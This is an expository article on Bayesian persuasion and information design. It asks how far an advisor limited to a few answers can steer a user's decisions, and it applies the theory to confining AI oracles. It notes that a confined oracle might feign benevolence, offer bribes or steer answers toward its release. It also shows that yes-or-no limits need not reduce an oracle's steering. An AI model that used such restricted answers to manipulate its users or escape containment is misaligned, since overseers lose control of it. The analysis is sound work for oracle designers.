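# How much an advisor can steer decisions through restricted answers

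## Advisors, restricted answers and what counts as influence

An advisor knows more about a question than the user, the person who has to act on it, and may prefer a different outcome. Often the advisor can choose from only a few possible answers. A loan officer investigates a borrower at length and then enters one grade on the bank's internal scale. A food inspector gives a kitchen a hygiene score, and a school sums up months of work in a letter grade. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, cite a 1998 count of the rating scales used inside the fifty largest American banks. The scales ranged from two grades to the low twenties, with a median of five passing grades.

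Information design is the branch of economics that studies how far an advisor can shift a user's decision through restricted answers. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe it as the study of how much information alone can influence behavior. In these models, the advisor (the "sender" in the economists' papers) gives an answer, and the user (the "receiver") reads it and decides. Nobody pays or threatens the user. The answer format is the set of answers the advisor can give.

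### Oracles

AI safety researchers encountered the same problem with oracles, AI systems that affect the world only by answering questions. The design is meant to get useful work from a possibly dangerous system while denying it every other kind of action. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle still affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them. A capable enough oracle might feign benevolence, offer bribes, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. *Thinking inside the box*, an earlier paper on the design, also found serious difficulties even with this narrow use of AI.

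Nobody knows how persuasive such a system could be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst: an unrestricted oracle could give at least one output that would get it released, and it would choose that output. One of their two remedies is to limit the oracle to a short list of answers, because an answer like "yes" leaves no room for the bribe or long argument that free text could contain. The most extreme version of what they call a low-bandwidth oracle gets a single question and may answer only yes or no. They think it highly unlikely that either answer would get it released.

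That argument addresses release, but not the oracle's influence on the decision the user asked about. A company that asks an oracle whether to buy a supplier will act on the answer, and the oracle still determines whether that answer is yes or no. The economic theory applies to machines as readily as to people, because it requires only a description of what the advisor gains from each outcome and how it turns knowledge into answers.

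Bits measure how much information an answer format can carry. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers, and an answer from a list of k carries at most log2 k bits. The maximum is one bit for yes or no, about 2.3 bits for a five-grade scale, and 10 bits for a list of 1,024 possible answers. Answers that the user could have guessed carry less, so an advisor who says yes nine times in ten conveys under half a bit per answer on average.

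### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that set up the modern theory. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. Before she hears anything, she and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, which is called the prior. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more (ties are assumed to go in the prosecutor's favor). The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

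The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law obliges him to report the results. In the abstract, he chooses an answering rule, which is a possibly random mapping from the facts to the answer "guilty" or "innocent". He chooses the rule before he knows the facts and cannot depart from it afterwards, and the judge knows the rule. Economists call this assumption commitment. It is strong, though Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings that come close to it, such as a school's published grading policy or a clinical trial that researchers must register before they enroll anyone.

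The judge acquits everybody if the prosecutor's rule carries no information, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if it is fully honest. The prosecutor can win more convictions than either rule gives. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) shows how, using ten defendants sorted into two bins. Under the honest rule, the three guilty defendants are in the bin marked "convict" and the seven innocent ones are in the bin marked "acquit". If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant to the "convict" bin, three of the four people in it are guilty, and the judge, who cannot tell them apart, still convicts all four. Moving a second lowers the guilty share to three in five, and moving a third lowers it to one half, where she is only just willing to convict. Moving a fourth would lower it to three in seven, and she would acquit the whole bin.

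So the prosecutor stops at three. He answers "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She knows the rule and why the prosecutor chose it, so she isn't being fooled, and each of her verdicts is the best one available given what she has heard.

Without the prosecutor's answers, the judge would acquit all 100 defendants and be right about the 70 innocent ones. With those answers, she correctly convicts 30, correctly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is again right about 70. The answers replace 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. If she minds the two errors equally, she is exactly as well off as before, even though an advisor limited to two words has raised the conviction rate from 0% to 60%.

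The answer also carries little information. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact with probability p is its entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 0.88 bits at p = 0.3. The judge has no uncertainty left after the prosecutor's "innocent" and one bit after his "guilty", when guilt and innocence are equally likely. On average 0.6 bits remain, so the answer removes about 0.28, whereas an honest answer in the same format would remove all 0.88. The judge therefore learns less than a third as much from the rule that steers her most as she would from the honest rule, so limiting the information in an answer does not necessarily limit steering in the same proportion.

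### Splitting the prior

The judge's probability of guilt after an answer is her posterior, which is 0 after "innocent" and 0.5 after "guilty". Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the posteriors average 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. This equality holds for any user who knows the answering rule and updates by Bayes's rule, and the requirement is called Bayes plausibility. It means that no advisor can make such a user more convinced of guilt on average, because if one answer raises her probability, another must lower it.

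Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction, so any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some answering rule. Under that rule, the chance of giving an answer in a given state equals the posterior probability of that state after the answer, times how often the answer occurs, divided by the prior probability of the state. The chance of answering "guilty" when the defendant is innocent is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is the 3/7 above.

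The advisor's whole problem is then to choose how to split the prior. Write $\hat v(\mu)$ for the advisor's average payoff when the user holds posterior μ and acts on it, and τ(μ) for how often that posterior occurs. With no limit on the number of answers, the best the advisor can do from a prior μ₀ is

$$V(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\ \sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\hat v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0 .$$

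The prosecutor's payoff, plotted against the judge's probability of guilt, is a step, 0 below one half and 1 from there on. If a straight line joins two points on this graph, its height at the prior is the average payoff from splitting the prior into those two posteriors. The highest payoffs reachable this way, across all priors, form the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Economists call this construction concavification. For the prosecutor, the best line runs from the origin to the top corner of the step, so V is 2μ below one half. At a prior of 0.3, V is 0.6, and no investigation can give a higher average payoff. At priors of 0.5 or above, the curve and the graph coincide, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from an investigation.

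The same reasoning applies to any choice between two actions with two possible states. If the user's prior is below the threshold for the action the advisor prefers, and the advisor cares only about the action, the advisor can secure that action with a probability equal to the prior divided by the threshold. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) gives an example with higher stakes for the user, in which investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, and the two kinds are equally common. The investors need to be 7/8 sure that a project is good, so the firm can get 4/7 of its projects funded (0.5 divided by 0.875). A judge who insisted on being 0.9 sure would convict at most a third of defendants. As the user requires more certainty, the advisor can steer less, and the probability of the preferred action falls towards the rate that an honest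 advisor would produce.

The prosecutor can exploit the jump in the judge's behavior. Her action is the same at 0 as at just under 0.5, so he loses nothing when a study makes her certain of innocence, and designing it that way lets it return "guilty" more often. Where the user's response is smooth, this opportunity may disappear. Kamenica and Gentzkow work through an example with a lobbyist and a politician who sets policy on a continuous scale. Depending on how closely the lobbyist's ideal policy tracks the truth, the best choice is to commission a fully revealing study or none at all, except in a borderline case where every study is worth the same, so a slanted study never does strictly better.

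The same paper also shows that an advisor can achieve as much by recommending an action as with any other set of answers. When a user has two options, free text therefore gives the advisor no more influence in this model than yes or no, and the prosecutor would still get convictions in 60% of cases however much he could write.

### Why an informed user does not lose

The judge broke even, and no other choice of numbers would have left the judge worse off on average. A user who knows the answering rule, updates correctly and then picks the best action for each posterior does at least as well on average, by the user's own aims, as by ignoring the advisor. This is because ignoring the advisor is one of the strategies the user can choose. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives this argument.

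An older theorem by the statistician David Blackwell underlies it. One answering rule is more informative than another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. The prosecutor's rule is a noisy version of the honest one, with 3/7 of the "innocent" answers changed to "guilty". *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that every Bayesian decision-maker weakly prefers the more informative rule, whatever the prior and the stakes. Silence is the least informative rule. The judge's accuracy fits this order, at 100% with honest answers and 70% with either the prosecutor's answers or silence.

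A skilled advisor can leave the user no better off than they would be without the advice. When the judge hears "guilty", she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and when she hears "innocent", she acquits, as she would have done anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same with a firm that designs a free trial for a customer who would not otherwise buy. Under the trial that is best for the firm, customers who buy are only just willing to, and the firm captures the whole benefit of the information.

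The guarantee holds only on average, so an answer can still mislead the user in a particular case. It also covers only the user, not others affected by the decision, such as the 30 innocent people the judge convicts. More important for practice, it requires the user to choose the best action for her aims at every posterior, and this condition is easy to break. Suppose a second judge shares the first judge's aims but convicts out of habit whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.4. The prosecutor can now pool more innocent people with the guilty and get 75% of defendants convicted. This judge is right about 30 guilty defendants and 25 innocent ones, or 55 in 100, when she would have been right about 70 with no information from the prosecutor. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, give the exact condition for users who act by a fixed rule,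 such as a regulator bound to a prespecified test. More information never hurts if and only if the expected loss from the rule is a concave function of the posterior. The second judge's expected loss is not concave, because it jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at her threshold.

Some departures from perfect reasoning are harmless. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves that persuasion cannot hurt a user with the one kind of biased updating it models, however strong the bias. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) reviews earlier findings that some information is never worse than none under a broad variety of non-Bayesian updating rules. The stronger property, that more information is always better, fails much more easily and comes close to requiring Bayesian updating.

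Knowing the answering rule matters at least as much as arithmetic. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026), a judge who learns only some statistics about the rule convicts every time. Removing the prosecutor's commitment has the opposite effect, because the judge then has less reason to heed the answers. In the version of the example in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), a prosecutor free to say anything gets no convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the advisor gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game with the same rational user. Their 60% conviction rate is therefore also the most that a prosecutor less bound by a rule can achieve, provided the judge understands how that prosecutor behaves.

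### Three measures of influence

"How much influence does the advisor have?" can mean at least three things, and a bound on one need not bound the others.

| Case | Convictions | Judge is right | Information about guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |
| Honest yes or no | 30% | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| Prosecutor's best rule | 60% | 70% | 0.28 bits |
| Prosecutor's best rule, judge convicts at 0.4 | 75% | 55% | 0.15 bits |

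The shift in the probability of an action is the most natural measure for someone worried about an oracle, who usually fears that one particular thing will happen. For the first judge, the shift is 60 percentage points. But this measure can miss a lot. Suppose an advisor secretly answered "innocent" for all 30 guilty defendants and "guilty" for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who took the answers at face value would convict 30%, the same share as if the advisor were honest, but would be right in only 40 cases out of 100.

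Most of the economic theorems bound the advisor's payoff, including those of Aybas and Turkel on short lists of answers and of Le Treust and Tomala on limited channels. In the prosecutor's case the payoff equals the conviction rate, because he gets 1 per conviction, but in general payoffs and probabilities differ. An advisor who values one rare action a hundred times as much as any other can gain a great deal from a shift of one percentage point in that action's probability. We can therefore infer little about probabilities from a bound on the payoff unless the advisor's goals are specified, and an AI system's goals may be unknown.

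The user's loss depends on the benchmark. The first judge does no worse than if she ignored the advisor, and by the guarantee the same is true of every informed user who chooses well. But she reaches 30 fewer correct verdicts in every 100 than she would with an honest advisor limited to the same two words.

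## One decision with a fixed number of allowed answers

The prosecutor needs only two answers because the judge has only two options. Many users have more options, such as a doctor choosing among several treatments or a buyer among several suppliers, but the advisor may still have to answer with yes, no or one of a few grades. Aybas and Turkel worked out how much the advisor loses from such a limit. They still assume that the advisor commits to a rule and that the user is rational and knows the rule, but they allow any finite number of actions and of possible facts, which economists call states. The advisor learns the true state and gives one of k answers.

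Each answer leaves the user with one posterior, so k answers produce at most k posteriors. The advisor's best average payoff, in the notation used for the prosecutor, is

$$V(k)=\max\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i\,\hat v(\mu_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i\,\mu_i=\mu_0 ,$$

where τᵢ is how often answer i occurs. With a single answer the user learns nothing, so V(1) is what the advisor gets by staying silent. V(k) never falls as k rises, because the advisor can always leave an answer unused.

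Concavification needs a small change to handle a limit on the number of answers, and Aybas and Turkel call the result k-concavification. With three states, the user's possible beliefs fill a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the advisor's payoff forms a surface above it. An advisor with three answers picks three points on the surface so that the flat triangle between them passes over the prior, and the triangle's height there is the average payoff. An advisor with two answers picks only two points, and the straight line between them must pass over the prior. The k-concavification is the greatest height the advisor can reach at each prior with k points. The June 2026 version of the paper gives an equivalent method, which is to solve the ordinary persuasion problem within each slice through the prior (a line for two answers, a plane for three) and choose the slice with the highest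 payoff.

### When a short list costs the advisor nothing

The limit stops mattering once k reaches the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. Each threshold has a separate argument.

The advisor never needs more than one answer per action. If two answers lead the user to the same action, the advisor can replace both with one without changing the user's action. The user's new posterior is an average of the two old ones, and an action that is best at both of them is also best at their average.

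Suppose the advisor uses more answers than there are states, say four answers for three states. The four resulting beliefs are points in a triangle, so the advisor can always use some answers slightly more often and others slightly less while keeping the average belief equal to the prior. The advisor's average payoff changes at a constant rate along such a shift, so shifting in at least one of the two directions doesn't lower it. The advisor keeps shifting in that direction until one answer is no longer used.

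Limiting an oracle to yes or no doesn't reduce its influence over a yes-or-no decision, however complicated the facts are. The limit also doesn't reduce an advisor's influence over a judge who can choose among forty sentences, if the only uncertainty is whether the defendant is guilty, because two answers are enough to distinguish guilt from innocence.

Two answers are also enough for an advisor who wants one action and values all the others at zero, even if the user has a hundred options. The advisor can merge all the answers that lead to the desired action into one, and all the rest into another. The second merged answer is worth at least zero to the advisor, as the separate answers were. Cutting the list from a hundred answers to two therefore does not lower the chance of the desired action, which is usually what people fear from an oracle. A shorter list can hurt an advisor only if the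 advisor gains from several actions.

### What one more answer is worth

For that kind of advisor, Aybas and Turkel prove a bound on the value of each further answer. They set the advisor's lowest possible payoff to zero, where "possible" covers every belief the user might hold. Then, for k of two or more,

$$V(k+1)-V(k)\ \le\ \frac{2}{k+1}\,V(k+1)\ \le\ \frac{2}{k-1}\,V(k).$$

Adding a third allowed answer can at most triple the advisor's payoff, adding a fourth can at most double it, and adding an eleventh can raise it by at most 22%.

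The proof starts from the best rule with k + 1 answers and arranges those answers in a circle. Merging two neighbors into one answer gives a rule with k answers, and there are k + 1 ways to do this. Each original answer stays unmerged in all but two of these rules. Each merged answer contributes a payoff of at least zero, so the new rules keep, on average, at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the original payoff. The best rule with k answers does at least as well as that average, which proves the bound. With three answers, for example, each one stays unmerged in one of the three new rules, so V(2) is at least a third of V(3).

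The theorem's guarantee, though true, can be useless because it sets zero at the lowest possible payoff. Suppose an advisor gets 1 for a sale, 0 for no sale and −100 if the user cancels the whole contract, which the user would do at some beliefs. If three answers secure a sale every time, the payoff measured from the bottom is 101. With two answers, the theorem guarantees a third of that, or about −66 on the original scale, which is worse than the 0 the advisor could get by staying silent.

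Chaining the bound from one list length to the next gives a corollary for larger cuts:

$$V(k)\ \ge\ \frac{k(k-1)}{m(m-1)}\,V(m)\qquad\text{for } 2\le k\le m .$$

With ten states and ten actions, the corollary implies that an advisor cut from ten answers to two keeps at least 1/45 of the payoff. Aybas and Turkel show that the bound for a single step is the best possible, but the corollary multiplies worst cases that cannot all happen together. A direct argument gives a higher bound. If the advisor keeps the k − 1 answers that contribute most to the payoff and merges the rest, it preserves at least (k − 1)/m of V(m), which is 1/10 in this example. No higher bound holds in general. If ten states are equally likely and the user acts only when certain, two answers can identify only one state, with the other nine grouped together, so the advisor succeeds one time in ten instead of every time.

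These results are lower bounds on the advisor's payoff. A designer who shortens an oracle's list of answers wants an upper bound, and the only general one is that V(k) cannot exceed V(m). Cutting ten answers to two may therefore remove anywhere from none to nine tenths of what the advisor could gain. The lower bounds are still useful to a designer who already knows that V(2) is small, because ten answers can then yield at most ten times that amount.

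But the theorem puts no limit on V(2), because the factor 2/(k − 1) is infinite at k = 1. In the step from no answer to two answers, the prosecutor's payoff rises from 0 to 0.6. With a prior of 0.49, it would rise from 0 to 0.98.

### Five parts and one fault

Aybas and Turkel can calculate V(k) exactly for what they call belief-threshold games. In these games, the user has a safe default and one risky action for each state, and she takes a risky action only if she is sure enough that the state it matches is the true one. The advisor gets 1 if she takes any risky action and 0 if she takes the default.

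Suppose a machine has broken down because exactly one of its five parts has failed. The owner puts the probabilities for parts A to E at 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Replacing the right part gains her $250 and replacing a wrong one loses her $1,000, so she replaces a part only if she is at least 80% sure of it. The technician knows which part has failed and earns the same fee for any replacement. If he stays silent, she replaces nothing.

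| Answers allowed | Replacements | Gain from the last answer added | Most the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | – |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5 points | no bound |
| 3 | 62.5% | 25 points | 75 points |
| 4 | 100% | 37.5 points | 62.5 points |
| 5 | 100% | 0 points | 66.7 points |

With two answers, the technician says "A" whenever part A has failed, which is 30% of the time, and in another 7.5% of cases, when a different part has failed. "A" is then right exactly 80% of the time, which is just enough for her to replace part A. He can't get her to replace a part on both answers. Each answer would have to name a part and be right at least 80% of the time, so the two named parts would have to account for at least 80% of all failures, and the two most likely parts account for only 50%. The second answer has to cover all the remaining cases, and she does nothing when she hears it.

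With three answers, he can do the same for A and B, which gives 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. He still uses the third answer for the remaining cases, because the three most likely parts account for only 70% of failures.

The four parts most likely to fail, A, B, C and D, account for 85% of failures, which is enough. He now names the failed part whenever it is one of these four. When E has failed, he names one of the four at random, in proportion to how often each fails. Every answer is then right 85% of the time, so she replaces a part on every visit. When E has failed, she always replaces the wrong part.

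In general, let S_k be the total probability of the k likeliest states and T the user's threshold. For two or more answers, V(k) is 1 if S_k is at least T, and S_{k−1}/T otherwise. Until S_k reaches T, each new answer adds one persuasive recommendation, for a less likely state than the last, so additional answers tend to be worth less and less. When S_k reaches T, the leftover answer becomes persuasive too. When the technician's list grows from three answers to four, the number of persuasive answers rises from two to four, so the last useful answer is worth more than the one before it. A designer who extends an oracle's list one answer at a time therefore cannot assume that each addition matters less than the previous one.

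The jump also makes the outcome sensitive to small changes in how much certainty the user demands. If the owner insisted on 86% certainty instead of 80%, the technician would get a replacement in 81% of cases with four answers, down from 100%. If the owner insisted on only 70%, the technician would need just three answers to get one every time.

A short list of answers restrains the advisor most when the user has little idea what the truth is. Aybas and Turkel prove that, for any number of answers, the advisor does at least as well when the user's prior is more concentrated on a few states. With two answers, the advisor would secure a replacement in only 25% of cases if all five parts were equally likely to fail, but in 75% if A had a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each.

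Suppose instead that the technician earned a fee only for replacing part E. With two allowed answers, he could sell that part in 0.15/0.8, or about 19%, of cases, and allowing more answers would not raise that figure.

With two or three allowed answers, the owner gains nothing on average, because she replaces parts only when the odds are such that she breaks even. The four-answer rule just described earns her $62.50 per visit, but other rules are equally good for the technician and earn her nothing. An honest technician who could say only "A" or "not A" would earn her $75.

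### Whether the user gains from a shorter list

The owner in the repair example has no reason to shorten the technician's list, but in other cases a user does. In the 2021 version of their paper, Aybas and Turkel describe a politician who advertises to voters on an online platform. The politician can tell from browsing data that 65% of voters oppose the politician's ideology, 10% are weakly aligned with it and 25% are strongly aligned. The voters do not yet know where the politician stands. A voter donates if she is at least two-thirds sure that she is strongly aligned, clicks if she is that sure she is weakly aligned, hides the ad if she is that sure she is opposed, and otherwise ignores it. The politician values clicks and donations equally and cares about nothing else.

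With three different ads, the politician's best rule is to send one ad only to opponents, who hide it. Each of the other two goes to one aligned group plus enough opponents to make up a third of its audience. Together these two ads get a click or a donation from 52.5% of voters.

With two ads, only one can persuade. In the solution that Aybas and Turkel present, that ad goes to all the aligned voters and a few opponents, who make up about 7% of its audience. The share of voters who respond falls to roughly 37%, and those who respond are much less likely to be helping a politician they oppose. In the example, the average voter's payoff rises from about 44 to about 56, compared with 70 under full information. Neither rule is a noisier version of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them. The limit made the politician less effective and also happened to make the persuasive ad more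 useful to voters.

The example is fragile, though, because a different rule would get the politician the same response rate. The politician could mix opponents with only the strongly aligned voters and group the weakly aligned voters with the remaining opponents. This would leave the average voter at about 31, worse off than with three ads. Aybas and Turkel note that small changes in the voters' preferences would break the tie between the two rules. So users can gain from a shorter list, but whether they do depends on details they may not know in advance.

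When interests are close enough, the user never gains from limiting the advisor to fewer answers. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2024) studies states that vary along a continuous scale, such as the quality of a product, where only the user's estimate of the state matters. If the advisor always benefits from a better-informed user, the best rule divides the scale into intervals, reports which interval contains the truth, and uses every answer available. In one case, the user wants to match the state, the advisor wants her to overshoot it by a fixed percentage, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between her action and the action they prefer. The same cutoffs are still best for both of them. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the cutoffs are evenly spaced. Two grades then remove three quarters of the variance in the user's uncertainty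 and five grades remove 96%, so allowing fewer grades only makes her estimate less accurate.

A limit on answers can create a conflict. Lyu and colleagues consider a seller who wants to make a sale at a fixed price and a buyer who wants good value. The buyer also learns of a random extra cost before she decides. Under certain conditions on that cost, both would choose full disclosure if there were no limit. When only a few grades are allowed, they disagree about where to put the cutoffs. The seller wants fine distinctions among poorer products, where a slightly better estimate can still change whether the buyer purchases. The buyer cares more about telling the better products apart, because she will probably buy those.

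Other sellers want to hide part of the truth even when they have unlimited answers. Often, as the buyer's estimate improves, the chance of a sale rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The seller's best unrestricted rule in this case reveals low values exactly and gives the same answer for all values above some point. Lyu and colleagues prove that the best rule with a limited number of grades is less informative than the unrestricted rule, so by Blackwell's theorem the limit cannot make any buyer better off. This result does not apply to the politician's voters because they face three distinct kinds of state, which an advisor can group in ways that are impossible on a single scale.

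An advisor can also steer decisions by choosing where to place the cutoffs. Lyu and colleagues calculate the best fuel-efficiency label for a government that wants people to drive less as well as to choose their mileage sensibly. The label puts a wide range of the most efficient cars in its top class, because drivers who knew exactly how cheap their car was to run would drive it more. They point out that the 2023 US label also has a wide top class, which is consistent with their explanation but does not establish why regulators drew the classes that way.

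### How hard the best rule is to find

All these results assume that the advisor finds the best rule, which a finite search can do for small problems. Aybas and Turkel show that the advisor can restrict all but one of the posteriors to the corners of the regions of belief where the user takes a given action, so there are finitely many candidates to check.

The search gets harder when the advisor values actions differently. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 1 and 3 to the advisor, who can bring them about at most 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, and the format allows two answers. The best choice is the third action 20% of the time and the first 80% of the time, for an average value of 1.4. Ranking the actions by value times maximum frequency gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which would select the first two. That pair gives the advisor an average of only 1, because the two frequencies cannot add up to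 more than 100%. Aybas and Turkel compare this to a knapsack problem, in which the items that look best individually may not make the best load.

*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2016) proves that, for general problems, finding a rule that secures any fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, given a full description of the problem and a limit on the number of answers. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee the advisor even 1% of V(k) in every case.

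The theorem offers a designer little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and an advisor may face easy ones. The technician, for example, only needs to add up a few probabilities. Anyone who wants to know in advance how much influence a list of k answers would leave an oracle faces the same difficulty, since they would have to calculate V(k).

Dughmi and colleagues also show that the effect of limiting answers depends on what the advisor wants. In their main setting, a seller sets a price for one buyer, and an advisor who knows how much the buyer would pay gives the seller one of M answers. Suppose first that the advisor wants to maximize the seller's revenue. The buyer's value is one of ten numbers that double from 1 to 512, with probabilities chosen so that every one of these prices earns an uninformed seller 1 on average. A fully informed seller would earn 5.5. Each answer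 leads to one price, which adds at most 1 to average revenue, so two answers earn at most 2. In the same example with n possible values, M answers keep only a share of the full-information revenue proportional to M/n.

An advisor who instead wants to maximize the total gains from trade, whoever receives them, loses far less. Dughmi and colleagues prove that this advisor can get within any fixed percentage of the full-information result using a number of answers proportional to the logarithm of n. The seller, the buyer and the answer format are the same as before, so the loss from limiting answers depends on the advisor's goal as well as the number of answers allowed.

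The best rule, however, is easier to find for revenue than for total gains. For revenue, it sorts buyers into consecutive bands by value, and a fast algorithm finds the best bands exactly. For total gains, it can be more complicated, with bands that overlap or have gaps. Dughmi and colleagues give a fast method that achieves at least 32% of the best result with two answers, and close to 63% with many.

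Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, found more cases in which the advisor's problem can be solved efficiently. They start with symmetric problems, in which the options look alike to the user beforehand. For instance, an online shop knows the quality of n products and the margin on each, while the customer sees them in random order. The best rule scores each of the first k products by combining the shop's interests with the customer's, using a fixed weight, and recommends the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The customer's interests must be weighted enough that the customer does no worse on average than by picking blindly. Gradwohl and colleagues show how to compute this rule quickly for several broad classes of symmetric problem.

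They also prove that in symmetric problems, k answers always give at least k/n of the payoff from n answers, and that no higher share holds in general. Suppose one product in ten pays the shop a commission and customers like all ten equally. A shop that can recommend only the first or second product on the page can recommend the one with the commission 20% of the time. With ten answers, it could do so every time. The loss arises because the product with the commission changes from case to case. If it were always the first product, the shop could sell it every time without giving any information.

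When the options differ but their qualities are independent, even the unrestricted problem is hard to solve exactly. Gradwohl and colleagues can still approximate the best rule quickly if every answer must leave the user at least as well off as her best uninformed choice would. This condition holds, for example, when she has a safe option of known value that is as good as any other beforehand. Their method first selects k options to recommend and then calculates how often to recommend each. It guarantees at least 37.5% of the advisor's best payoff with two answers, and a refined version comes close to 63% when many answers are allowed.

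## Many decisions answered through one limited channel

A firm often presents dozens of projects to the same board, and a company with an oracle will probably ask it about many suppliers. The advisor can then decide how to spread what it knows across all its answers. Le Treust and Tomala's paper, which also contains the example of investors who must be 7/8 sure of a project, shows how much an advisor can gain this way.

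In the model, the advisor advises a user on n copies of the same decision. The facts behind them are independent draws from one prior, and the advisor knows them all. The advisor can use a communication channel k times. Each time, it sends a symbol from a fixed list and the user receives a symbol, which may be different if the channel is noisy. The advisor commits to a rule that turns the whole sequence of facts into a sequence of inputs. The user knows the rule and reads all k outputs before making her n choices. Each side's payoff is its average over the n decisions.

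### One message for every two projects

As before, half of the firm's projects are good, and the firm wants as many approvals as possible. If it can send one binary message per project, it says "good" about every good project and one in seven bad projects, and the investors approve 4/7 of all projects.

Now suppose the board allows only one binary message for every two projects. The firm could use each message to discuss one project and ignore the other. The investors would approve 4/7 of the projects the firm discussed and none of the rest, or 2/7 of all projects.

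Describing the projects in pairs works better. The firm says "good" if both projects in a pair are good and "bad" if both are bad. If exactly one is good, it says "good" one time in six. Out of 24 typical pairs, six contain two good projects, twelve contain one and six contain none. The firm says "good" about the first six pairs and two of the twelve mixed ones. These eight pairs contain 16 projects, of which 14 are good. Each is therefore good with probability 7/8, so the investors approve all 16, or 1/3 of the 48 projects.

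The firm can also describe 1,000 projects with 500 messages. Le Treust and Tomala show that as the number of projects grows at this ratio, the best approval rate approaches about 0.519, compared with 4/7, or about 0.571, with no limit on messages. Halving the number of messages therefore removes only about a tenth of the approvals.

### The capacity bound

The figure of 0.519 comes from a general theorem. Let C be the channel's capacity, the most information that one use can carry. A noiseless binary channel has a capacity of one bit. The advisor then has c = kC/n bits available per decision, which is half a bit in the example. In the notation used for the prosecutor, define

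$$V(\mu_0,c)=\sup_{\tau}\ \sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\hat v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0\quad\text{and}\quad H(\mu_0)-\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,H(\mu)\le c .$$

The first condition is Bayes plausibility. The left side of the second condition is the average drop in the user's uncertainty, which equals the mutual information between the fact and the answer. By the theorem, the advisor's best average payoff is at most V(μ₀, kC/n) for every n and k, and it converges to V(μ₀, c) as the number of decisions grows and the capacity per decision approaches c.

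For the firm, let λ be the share of projects that the investors approve and p the probability that a rejected project is good. The limit is the solution of two equations:

$$\tfrac12=\lambda\cdot\tfrac78+(1-\lambda)\,p,\qquad \tfrac12=\lambda\,H\!\left(\tfrac78\right)+(1-\lambda)\,H(p).$$

The first equation adds the good projects among those approved, 7/8 of which are good, to the good projects among those rejected. The total must be half of all projects. The second equation tracks the investors' uncertainty, which starts at one bit per project. The messages remove half a bit, so half a bit must remain on average. The solution is λ ≈ 0.519 and p ≈ 0.095.

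The firm aims for exactly 7/8 because more certainty would use up bits without winning more approvals. It would also like every rejected project to be bad, since a good project among the rejects could have helped get a bad one approved. It can achieve this with unlimited messages, but with half a bit per project, about one in ten rejected projects is good.

The loss is small partly because the firm's unrestricted rule conveys only 0.69 bits about each project. Over a long sequence, the firm therefore loses nothing when capacity is cut from 1 bit per project to 0.69, and only the further cut to 0.5 reduces approvals.

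The cap holds because the channel can carry at most kC bits in total, so the user can learn no more than that about the facts from the outputs. Since the facts are independent, the amounts she learns about each one add up to at most kC bits, for an average of at most kC/n bits per decision.

### Why linking the answers helps

Suppose the firm has 1,000 projects and can send only ten binary messages, which together allow 1,024 different answers. If it uses each message for a separate project, it wins 5.7 approvals on average. Instead, the firm can draw up 1,023 random sets of sixteen projects in advance and show the list to the investors. It then names a set that contains at least 14 good projects, or uses the remaining answer to say that there is none. Each set has only about a 1 in 480 chance of qualifying, but the chance that at least one of them qualifies is over 80%. When the firm names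 a set, the investors approve all sixteen projects in it, so the firm averages about 13 approvals from the same ten messages. The theorem shows that no rule can average more than about 21.

Le Treust and Tomala prove the second part of their theorem with much longer lists of this kind, which they take from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's receiver decodes each message and accepts it, but a rational user forms her beliefs from everything she has read. Le Treust and Tomala therefore also had to prove that her beliefs are close to the intended ones in almost every decision.

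Solving the two equations for other capacities shows how the firm's limit changes:

| Bits available per project | Highest share of projects approved |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.69 or more | 57% |

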